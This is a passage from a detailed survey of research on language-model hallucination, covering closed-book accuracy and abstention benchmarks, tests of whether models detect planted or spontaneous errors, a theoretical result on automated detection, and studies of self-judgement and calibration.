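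A low hallucination rate on this test can also reflect a general tendency to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B declined 87% of the questions about invented things, but it also declined 83% of the Wikipedia questions. GPT-4o declined 58% of the questions about invented things and 4% of the Wikipedia questions. The comparison is rough because the Wikipedia questions asked for precise details, but GPT-4o's refusals depended much more than Llama's on whether an answer existed.

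Size seems to matter less when the model has a document to work from. HalluLens cites a December 2024 leaderboard on summarising news articles, in which an automatic classifier found inconsistencies in 5.4% of summaries by Llama 3.1 8B and 3.9% of those by the 405B version. The much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B had a rate of 25.2%. Summarising doesn't require a model to have memorised the facts, which may be why the 8B model came so close to one 50 times larger.

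### The rise in o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Their system card, a report on testing published with the release, listed hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people. The older o1 had a hallucination rate of 16% and an accuracy of 47%, according to figures that Anand (2025) collected from system cards. o3 was more accurate than o1, at 59%, while o4-mini scored 36%.

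OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct and more incorrect ones. If the published rates are shares of all questions, o1 abstained on 37 questions in 100 and o3 on 8, and o3 would have given 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results partly to its smaller size and more limited knowledge, but said it needed more research to explain the difference between o1 and o3.

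The next generation made fewer errors in a different test, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which compares models on real user requests with web search available. Of o3's claims, 12.7% were incorrect, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The share of responses with at least one major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. GPT-5 with reasoning still made 7.2 correct claims per response, against 7.7 for o3, so its lower error rate was not simply the result of saying much less.

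### Current models without search

The most recent closed-book results come from AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a question about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Models have no search or other tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

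In November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%, meaning that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Grok 4 about 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, at 36%, but the best net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at only 4.8. Just three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question.

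Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's accuracy might be due to its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion weights. However, size was a poor predictor of the hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%.

A later version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard ranks GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), an arrowtsx.dev blog post that quotes the same benchmark, gives GPT-5.5's hallucination rate as 86%. If both figures come from the same setting, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. That would be about 12 percentage points lower than GPT-5, even though GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 5 points higher.

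The blog post argues that training on large volumes of factual data teaches models to always give an answer. It contrasts DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and a hallucination rate of 94%, with GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights and a rate of 28%. But the two models come from different developers, so the gap could easily reflect their training, as did the gap between the two 70-billion-weight Llama models.

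GPT-6 Astra reversed the pattern in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. Because the higher accuracy also left fewer questions to get wrong, the number of wrong answers must have fallen by at least 44%.

OpenAI's own test also favoured Astra, but the hallucination rates were very different. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company first published rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, changed them to 2% and 9.4%, and then restored the original figures. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details about the test, such as how many items it contains. Without these details, the 4.2% cannot be compared with the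 51%, even though both are called hallucination rates.

Anthropic's results show that newer models don't always abstain more. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model answered 60.1% of Anthropic's internal set of hard questions correctly without search and was unsure about 12.9%, leaving 27% wrong. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, much like o3, and its net score was slightly lower.

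In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark that had become too easy for current models. This lowered most scores, so results on the new version, v1.1, are not comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on v1.1 with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57% of the questions it does not answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

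Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, probably because it abstains from most questions.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy was at least 45%. The benchmark calculates the hallucination rate only over questions the model did not answer correctly, although the article presents the 4.2% as a share of factual questions. The model therefore gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

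The choice between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon depends on how serious an error would be. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score when each wrong answer loses one point. With a nine-point penalty, which Kalai and colleagues associate with a 90% confidence threshold, the same answers would give Fable 5.2 about −29 points per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 24.

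## Whether models can spot hallucinated text written as a test

Recognition is the ability to judge whether a text contains hallucinated content. A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee it, because a model may accept a false sentence in someone else's text that it would never write itself. To measure recognition, researchers mix texts containing known errors with correct ones and ask a model to judge each one. The 2023 survey's claim that models have difficulty recognising hallucinations is based on HaluEval, a benchmark that works this way.

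### False answers written to order

Li and colleagues assembled 35,000 samples. From existing datasets, they took 10,000 questions with correct answers, 10,000 conversations with correct replies and 10,000 news articles with correct summaries, and had ChatGPT write a false version of each answer, reply and summary. The other 5,000 samples are ordinary requests with replies that ChatGPT wrote without being told to make mistakes.

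For each question, ChatGPT received the right answer, a background passage and an instruction to write something plausible but false. In one example from the instructions, the question is which American highway, nicknamed Midland Trail, leads to Zilpo Road. The passage names U.S. Highway 60, and the false answer is "U.S. Highway 70". The instructions also described other errors, such as misreading the question, drawing a faulty inference, or answering too generally or too specifically. For conversations, ChatGPT had to replace one name with another, as in an example that names Steven Spielberg instead of Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight*.

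ChatGPT wrote two false answers for each sample. Li and colleagues then showed it examples in which the right answer was chosen over a wrong one, and asked it to pick the better of its own two. The benchmark therefore contains the false answers that ChatGPT selected as more convincing.

For the human-labelled part, the researchers started with 52,000 requests, sampled three replies to each, and kept the 5,000 requests whose replies differed most, since disagreement is a sign of hallucination. Three people judged each reply using a search engine, and the majority judgement became the label. They found hallucinations in 977 replies, or 19.5%. One suggested that the oldest photograph of a cat was an 1840 daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon", which the labellers could not verify. Because the researchers picked requests likely to produce hallucinations, 19.5% probably overstates how often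 ChatGPT hallucinated in ordinary use.

In the question-answering test, a model receives a question and either the correct answer or the false one, chosen at random. It doesn't receive the background passage. It must reply "Yes" if the answer contains false or hallucinated information and "No" if it doesn't, so it should reply "No" for Highway 60 and "Yes" for Highway 70.

### Testing the 2023 scores

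The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for seven of the eleven models that Li and colleagues tested. The last two rows show what a model would score by giving the same verdict every time.

| Model | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | Human-labelled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 69.78 | 64.73 | 57.75 | 75.00 |
| ChatGPT | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 | 79.44 |
| text-davinci-002 | 60.05 | 60.81 | 47.77 | 80.42 |
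| GPT-3 | 49.21 | 50.02 | 51.23 | 72.72 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.60 | 43.99 | 49.55 | 20.46 |
| Vicuna 7B | 60.34 | 46.35 | 45.62 | 19.48 |
| Alpaca 7B | 6.68 | 17.55 | 20.63 | 9.54 |
| Always "No" | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 80.46 |
| Always "Yes" | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 19.54 |

On the human-labelled replies, always answering "No" would have beaten every model in the paper's main comparison, although text-davinci-002 came within 0.04 points. Llama 2 and Vicuna scored almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "Yes", and probably did nearly that, so their low scores are weak evidence of whether they could tell good replies from bad.

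Alpaca scored 6.68% on questions, probably because most of its replies were neither "Yes" nor "No" and the scoring counted them as wrong. If it had always answered "Yes" or "No", a score this low on a balanced test would mean it was very good at telling true answers from false ones, since reversing its answers would give 93%.

The paper also reports two different scores for ChatGPT on the human-labelled replies, 79.44% in the main comparison and 86.22% in a later table on ways to improve recognition, and does not explain the difference. The lower score is just below what always answering "No" would get, and the higher one is almost six points above it.

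Accuracy doesn't show whether a model misses errors or raises false alarms. Li and colleagues also report that ChatGPT failed to recognise 3,109 hallucinated answers, 891 hallucinated dialogue replies and 3,868 hallucinated summaries. They don't say how many hallucinated samples they showed it, but a random choice should have produced about 5,000 for each task. If so, ChatGPT missed about 62% of the hallucinated answers and 77% of the summaries, but only 18% of the dialogue replies.

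The remaining mistakes must be false alarms. ChatGPT was 72% accurate in dialogue, but 1,869 of its 2,760 wrong verdicts there were on correct replies, a false alarm rate of about 37%. The rate was about 13% for questions and 6% for summaries. By this calculation, ChatGPT erred mostly by accepting hallucinated answers and summaries, but in dialogue it more often rejected correct replies.

These are inferences from totals that may contain errors. The paper lists 3,106 missed summaries of the first type, but reports elsewhere that ChatGPT wrote only 2,614 of that type.

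### True statements with a hallucination label

That first type consists of summaries that are factually correct but include something the article doesn't establish. In the instructions' example, a dog walker found an injured chameleon in Marl Park. According to the article, an animal charity called it an abandoned and neglected pet, and vets had to put it down. The "hallucinated" summary reports that a chameleon found in a Cardiff park has been put down after its owners abandoned and neglected it.

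Most readers would accept this summary, but a strict judge could object that the article never mentions Cardiff and that an inspector describes release by the owners only as a possibility. The reference summary, which the example treats as correct, also places the discovery in Cardiff. Maynez and colleagues found the same problem in 2020, when most of the journalists' summaries contained material missing from the articles they summarised.

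A model that answers "No" for such a summary may therefore be defining hallucination differently rather than failing to notice something. The question is also ambiguous, because "non-factual or hallucinated information" could mean claims that are false or claims that the article doesn't support.

Similarly, some of the answers to questions that are labelled false may not be false. ChatGPT wrote about half of them (5,102) after being told to make them too general or too specific, and an answer can be too general without being false. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the samples is limited by how well ChatGPT follows complicated instructions, and that the samples still need quality control. The number of wrong labels is unknown, so we can't tell what score a perfect judge would get.

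### The effect of supplied evidence

Li and colleagues tried three ways of improving ChatGPT's verdicts.

| Condition | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | Human-labelled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 | 86.22 |
| With retrieved knowledge | 76.83 | 73.80 | not tested | 90.73 |
| With reasoning steps | 59.58 | 71.39 | 61.21 | 86.50 |
| With a correct answer for contrast | 49.19 | 68.67 | 49.46 | not tested |

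Facts retrieved from Wikipedia helped most with questions, where they raised accuracy by 14 points. They could also turn an extrinsic error into an intrinsic one, which contradicts text in the prompt. For example, ChatGPT no longer had to know which highway is called Midland Trail if a retrieved passage named Highway 60. It only had to notice that "Highway 70" contradicted the passage.

The gain in dialogue was only 1.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge doesn't easily expose the kinds of error they planted there. There is another possible reason in the failure counts. If two thirds of ChatGPT's mistakes in dialogue were false alarms, finding more of the planted errors could not have helped much.

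Evidence in the prompt is also not enough for a model to spot hallucinated text. ChatGPT was given the article with every summary, yet it did worse on summaries than on questions without any evidence. An article is much longer than a passage about one road, and a summary makes several claims that each need checking. The doubtful labels probably contributed too.

Asking ChatGPT to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict lowered its score on questions by three points and raised its score on summaries by about the same amount. Reasoning can bring out a contradiction between two texts, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks. The test is weak evidence about current reasoning models, because it used a 2023 chat model that had not been through the reinforcement learning they receive.

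In the last condition, ChatGPT received the correct answer alongside the false one and had to tell them apart. Its accuracy fell to chance on questions and summaries, even though this condition looks as if it should have been the easiest. Li and colleagues attribute this to how closely the false samples resemble the true ones. The task was probably harder for ChatGPT in particular, because the benchmark used the false answers that ChatGPT had already selected as most convincing.

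*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) independently supports the resemblance. It examines detectors that compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On a simpler set of artificial errors, hallucinated and faithful answers had average scores of 0.493 and 0.110, with no overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.332 and 0.302. At the setting the study used, the embedding method flagged every faithful answer as a hallucination, whereas GPT-4o-mini, asked for a verdict, flagged 7%. The comparison suggests that HaluEval's errors are easier to find by reading than by measuring similarity, although a low false alarm rate is useful only if the judge also catches many hallucinations.

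### Newer models on HaluEval

Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) ran HaluEval on models from 2024 and early 2025 as part of *aiXamine*, a suite of safety and security tests. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) added newer models in a later version. Both versions report one combined score per model for questions, dialogue and summaries. ChatGPT's 2023 average of 64.5% on the three tasks is a rough point of comparison, though the prompts may differ.

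| Model | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.3% |

The 2023 finding that models do little better than chance no longer holds for good models, but they still get more than one verdict in five wrong. Progress has been slow, with Grok 4.1 Fast scoring only two points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash, from the previous generation. The remaining cases may be hard to judge, or the models may be approaching the highest score that faulty labels allow. Researchers would need to recheck HaluEval's samples to separate these explanations.

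Some of the 2026 scores probably don't measure how well the models spot hallucinated text. Five Qwen3.5 models, with between 4 billion and 122 billion weights, all scored between 49.7% and 50.3%, though models of such different sizes are unlikely to be equally able. They probably either gave the same verdict almost every time or replied in a form that the scoring didn't handle properly. The same models scored above 83% on a test of answering from incomplete, contradictory or counterfactual passages, higher than either Grok model.

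Most of the commercial models in the 2026 study were small, fast versions, and Deniz and colleagues last tested them in late 2025. The results therefore don't show how well the strongest systems of late 2026 would do.

How well a model does also depends heavily on who planted the errors and how. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a benchmark in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, reports that GPT-4o detected hallucinations with nearly 89% accuracy on English questions and over 80% on English summaries. The same model scored 70% on HaluEval. On *Halluverse-M^3*, GPT-4o also beat the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all the models did worst in Hindi.

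A detector trained on HaluEval could learn to judge answers by their length rather than their truth. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated and correct answers in the benchmark follow different patterns of length. The instructions given to ChatGPT allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one, a large difference when the right answer is a single word such as "Conservative".

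### Medical answers, with and without the source

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of the same kind for medicine, with 10,000 questions drawn from research abstracts. Qwen2.5-14B wrote the false answers. Each had to be within 10% of the length of the right answer, so that length would not reveal which was false. A second program rejected false answers that meant nearly the same as the right one.

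Three other models then had to choose between the false answer and the right one without seeing the abstract. Pandit and colleagues normally kept a false answer only if it fooled at least one model. They classed it as hard if it fooled all three and easy if it fooled only one. If repeated attempts fooled no model, they kept the one most similar to the right answer and classed it as easy.

They scored detection by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R), the two measures that Hron and colleagues used, into a single figure:

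F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a model can score above 0.5 by guessing. If half the answers are hallucinated, a model that flags every answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

| Model | F1 without the abstract | F1 with the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.619 | 0.852 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.515 | 0.838 |
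| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.606 | 0.676 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medical) | 0.484 | 0.424 |

Without the abstract, only GPT-4o, out of 14 models, scored higher than a model would by flagging every answer as false, assuming half the answers were false. With the abstract, all ten general-purpose models did. Judging by the published precision figures, GPT-4o mini caught about 50% of the false answers without the abstract and 86% with it, while its precision rose slightly. GPT-4o's score on hard cases rose from 0.625 to 0.811 when it was given the abstract.

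Evidence therefore improved recognition more here than in HaluEval, but the evidence was ideal because each abstract contained what the model needed to answer the question. A real search may find nothing relevant or return false information. OpenBioLLM got worse with the evidence, according to Pandit and colleagues' figures, although they write that every model benefited. The four medically trained models gained about half as much on average as the general ones, which suggests they used the text less effectively.

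Some of the low scores without the abstract result from how the errors were selected. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B as filters, keeping only errors that fooled at least one of them. They then tested the same three models on those errors, so low scores from these models are unsurprising.

MedHallu also uses the word "hallucination" loosely. About 76% of its false answers misinterpret the question. In the paper's example of this type, the question is whether high doses of vitamin C help patients with sepsis survive, and the answer makes the true but irrelevant statement that vitamin C dissolves in water and plays a role in immune function. Another type, incomplete information, includes answering "Penicillin kills bacteria" to a question about how penicillin treats a throat infection.

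A small Qwen model detected 54% of the incomplete answers and 77% of those with invented evidence. Pandit and colleagues conclude that partly accurate claims are harder to detect than outright fabrication. However, there are good grounds for classifying the penicillin answer as not hallucinated.

Allowing models to reply "not sure" raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers. Qwen2.5 14B improved from 0.619 to 0.762 and gave a verdict on 28%. GPT-4o mini almost never used the option. A tool that judges one answer in three may be useful to a doctor who can check the rest, but it would not work as an automatic filter. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, still includes MedHallu as its test of hallucination detection.

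### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors arise differently from spontaneous ones. The model that wrote "Highway 70" had the right answer in its prompt and changed it on purpose. When DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, it lacked the information, and another model that also lacked it could not have corrected the error. Planted errors are also often small changes to a correct text, while a spontaneous error may run through a whole reply.

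Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, tested recognition on real conversations instead. They took 400 English conversations, each with two requests and two replies, from a collection of 2023 chats between people and 25 models. Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%). Of these, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's request and 9 with the rest of the conversation. The 85 include replies that merely ignored the request, such as one that described amphetamine when the user had asked how to make it.

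Six open models then judged each reply. Qwen3-32B did best, with an F1 of 0.639. It flagged 256 replies, of which 162 contained hallucinations, and missed 89 others that did. Its accuracy was 77%, compared with 69% for accepting every reply. Flagging every reply would give an F1 of 0.478. Llama 3.3 70B scored barely higher, at 0.508, and Mistral 7B scored below 0.478.

The human annotators didn't always agree either. On the 400 replies that all three judged independently, the average F1 between pairs of annotators was 0.738. The best model's 0.639 looks better next to that figure than next to a perfect score. Some replies are hard to classify even for trained people, so a model can't be expected to match every label.

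Majority votes among several models did no better than Qwen3-32B alone, which suggests that the models tended to make the same mistakes. Including the earlier part of the conversation helped Qwen3-32B slightly and made most of the others worse. None of the six was a leading commercial model, so the results mainly reflect how ordinary open models performed in 2025.

HaluEval's human-labelled replies also contain spontaneous errors, and models had trouble doing better on these, too, than if they had given the same answer every time. In that part of the test, ChatGPT judged replies that ChatGPT had written, which raises the separate problem of whether a model can judge its own answers.

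### What a detector can learn from correct examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether automatic detection is possible even in principle. They describe a game with a list of candidate "worlds", each defined by which of all possible statements are true in it. An adversary secretly picks one world and a language model. K is the set of statements true in that world, and G is the set of the model's possible outputs. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

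The detector receives the true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. At each step, it can also check whether a particular statement belongs to a particular candidate world or to the model's outputs. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some step onward. Its time and computing power are unlimited, but it gets no feedback on whether its guesses are correct.

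In the paper's example, the statements are the whole numbers and each candidate world contains the multiples of one number. If K is the even numbers, a model that outputs multiples of 4 never hallucinates, while one that outputs multiples of 3 does, because it will produce odd numbers such as 3, 9 and 15. Karbasi and colleagues claim that no detector can succeed for this list of worlds, but this appears to be a mistake, because the number 2 must appear eventually, and from then on the smallest number received identifies the world.

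A different list does defeat every detector. Suppose only statement 1 is true in world 1, only statements 1 and 2 are true in world 2, and so on, and every statement is true in one further world. A model that outputs every statement hallucinates in every world except the further one.

The adversary presents statements 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector guesses that the model does not hallucinate. The detector must make this guess at some point, because everything so far fits the world in which all statements are true. Suppose it does so at statement 50. The adversary then repeats the first 50 statements until the detector changes its guess, which it must eventually do because these are all the truths of world 50, where the model does hallucinate. The adversary then moves on to statement 51 and continues until the guess changes back. Repeating this process keeps the detector switching forever.

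By the general theorem, detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when a learner could identify its world from the same statements. Identifying the world is a problem from the 1960s called language identification in the limit, and mathematicians have long known that it can be solved only for quite restricted lists of worlds.

In the simpler direction of the proof, a detector that can identify the world checks the model's outputs against it one by one and eventually finds any false output. In the other direction, the learner treats each candidate world as if it were a model's output. It discards worlds that lack a statement it has received, and uses the detector to discard worlds that contain false statements. Eventually, the first world on the list that passes both tests is the right one.

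Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable list of worlds if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. The detector only has to check whether the model can output any of the statements labelled false so far. In the example above, if world 50 is the real one, statement 51 eventually arrives with the label "false", and the detector can then prove that the model hallucinates.

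This positive result assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a label, which no real dataset could provide. The negative result rules out only a guarantee of detecting whether a model ever hallucinates, under the worst possible choice of world and order of examples. It doesn't rule out a detector that judges most individual statements correctly, so GPT-4o's scores on HaluEval and MedHallu are compatible with it.

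Supplied evidence overcomes the obstacle in much the same way as labels do. A detector that could look up whether any statement is true could check the model's outputs directly, without having to infer what is true from examples. Pandit and colleagues gave their judges something close to this ability when they added the abstract.

Karbasi and colleagues say their theorems support training on human feedback, which marks some responses as bad. They leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it would still work if some labels were wrong. Wrong labels already matter in practice, because a detector trained on HaluEval would learn from some true statements labelled as hallucinations.

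## Whether models can judge their own answers

When a model judges its own answer, the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict. If training has led the model to associate Australia's capital with Sydney, that association makes "Sydney" a likely answer and "yes" a likely reply when someone asks whether Sydney is right. A model trained on different text might not share the error. The answer is usually also in the context when the model judges it, so it can influence the verdict as it influences any later token. Opening a new session removes this influence but leaves the weights unchanged.

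Neither obstacle makes self-judgement impossible. When asked for Australia's capital, a model can sample "Sydney" even if it gives "Canberra" a higher probability, and it could then correctly judge "Sydney" to be wrong. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it. For example, multiplying two proposed factors of a number takes less work than finding them.

### The probability of "True"

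*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and fairly hopeful study from Anthropic, tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion weights, nearly all of them without any training as assistants. A model answered a question. The researchers then gave it a prompt containing the question, its answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability it assigned to "(A)", which they call P(True).

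The tests covered trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school maths problems and programming tasks. Self-judgement improved with model size in almost all cases. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True), its estimated probability that the answer was correct, above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also improved its self-judgement, mainly on tasks with short answers.

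Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question, graded them, and trained an extra output of the network to estimate the share that would be correct. They call this estimate P(IK), for "I know". The table gives its AUROC for the largest model, after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

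| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A predictor trained on trivia questions to estimate whether a model would answer correctly was not much better than guessing on story completion or school maths. On new tasks, its probability estimates were often poorly calibrated even where it was good at ranking questions by how likely the model was to get them right. It mostly underestimated the model's chances of answering correctly.

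P(IK) did respond to evidence in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model's P(IK) was 18%, and it rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on Idaho's hall of fame. But the predictor could also work by learning which questions are hard for any model. To test this, the researchers compared two models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was between 0.46 and 0.48 on the questions that only it got right, and about 0.41 on those that only the other got right. The score therefore reflected what the particular model knew, but only slightly.

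### Calibration after assistant training

GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training but much less so as a finished assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured this on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using the probability the model gave each answer letter as its confidence.

A model can be overconfident in this way while its scores still contain useful information about which answers are likely to be right. Kadavath and colleagues tested an assistant trained on human feedback that looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so the original scores must already have contained this information.

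Both studies are now history as far as the models go, but more recent open models show the same decline. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the pre-trained and assistant versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

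ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, and acc_m and conf_m are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets half of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12.

Across the six models, average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 before assistant training to 0.22 after it, while accuracy rose by about five percentage points. Most of the increase in ECE remained when the researchers ran the assistants without the chat format, so the training itself was the main cause.

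It is less clear which stage of training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to instruction tuning and reports that training on human feedback added little more. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why next-token training should produce calibrated answers, but the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning. The two papers may be compatible, even though instruction tuning is also next-token training, because the theory covers only questions like those in the training data, and exam questions may not resemble the instructions a model was tuned on. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) predicts that poor calibration will continue as long as developers optimise accuracy without measuring calibration.

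### Answers in the model's own turn

Chat formats label each message as coming from the user or from the model. To find out whether the label affects confidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the user's message or the model's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways: as P(True), as a percentage the model wrote, and as a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer was in the model's message.

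| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU, multiple choice | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The first four rows are averages over the six open models. The effect appears in both factual questions and mathematics. Its direction is somewhat surprising, because assistants are known for agreeing with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly responds as if an answer in its own turn must have been given for good reason.

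On the multiple-choice questions, though, the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, including those it would never have picked. The experiment therefore tests the effect of labelling an answer as the model's own more than the effect of the model having written it. In the percentage version, the wording also differed slightly between the two cases, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

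Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score. This improved calibration, but almost any change that lowered confidence would have done so, even if the model became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only one option in four is correct, so confidence should average 25%, but it averaged between about 50% and 79%, depending on the method, for answers in the model's own turn.

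### False claims that a model rejects in a new session

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 would reject false claims that they had made to justify a wrong answer. It used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular college, and those in the third listed 12 one-way flights and asked whether they connected two cities. The correct answer in both of these sets was always no.

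Both models nearly always opened with "Yes" or "No" and then explained. In one case GPT-4 answered that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about this false claim in a new session, it replied that Hale's college was Bowdoin. They call this a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false claim that a model makes to fit an earlier mistake but rejects when asked about it separately.

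| Task | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators (facts) | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Primes (mathematics) | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Flights (text in the prompt) | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

The paper's results for ChatGPT are slightly inconsistent. It lists 98 rejected claims out of 153 for senators, or 64%, which would lower the average to about 66%.

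The test scored only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have got 100%. This is a serious problem for the prime number task, because a model with a habit of answering "No" would wrongly deny that 10,733 is prime and then correctly deny that 3 divides it, without understanding either answer. The habit can't explain the results on the other two tasks, where the original mistake was a "Yes". GPT-4 also correctly confirmed that Hale had represented New Hampshire, so it did not always answer "No".

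These results suggest that models can recognise some of their own errors. GPT-4 rejected about three quarters of its false claims about senators using the same weights that had produced them, so missing knowledge can't explain most of those errors. The results cover both intrinsic hallucinations (the invented flights) and extrinsic ones (the invented degrees). But Zhang and colleagues had made recognition easy by finding the false claim, turning it into a short question and removing the answer it was meant to support. GPT-4 only occasionally admitted a mistake within the original reply.

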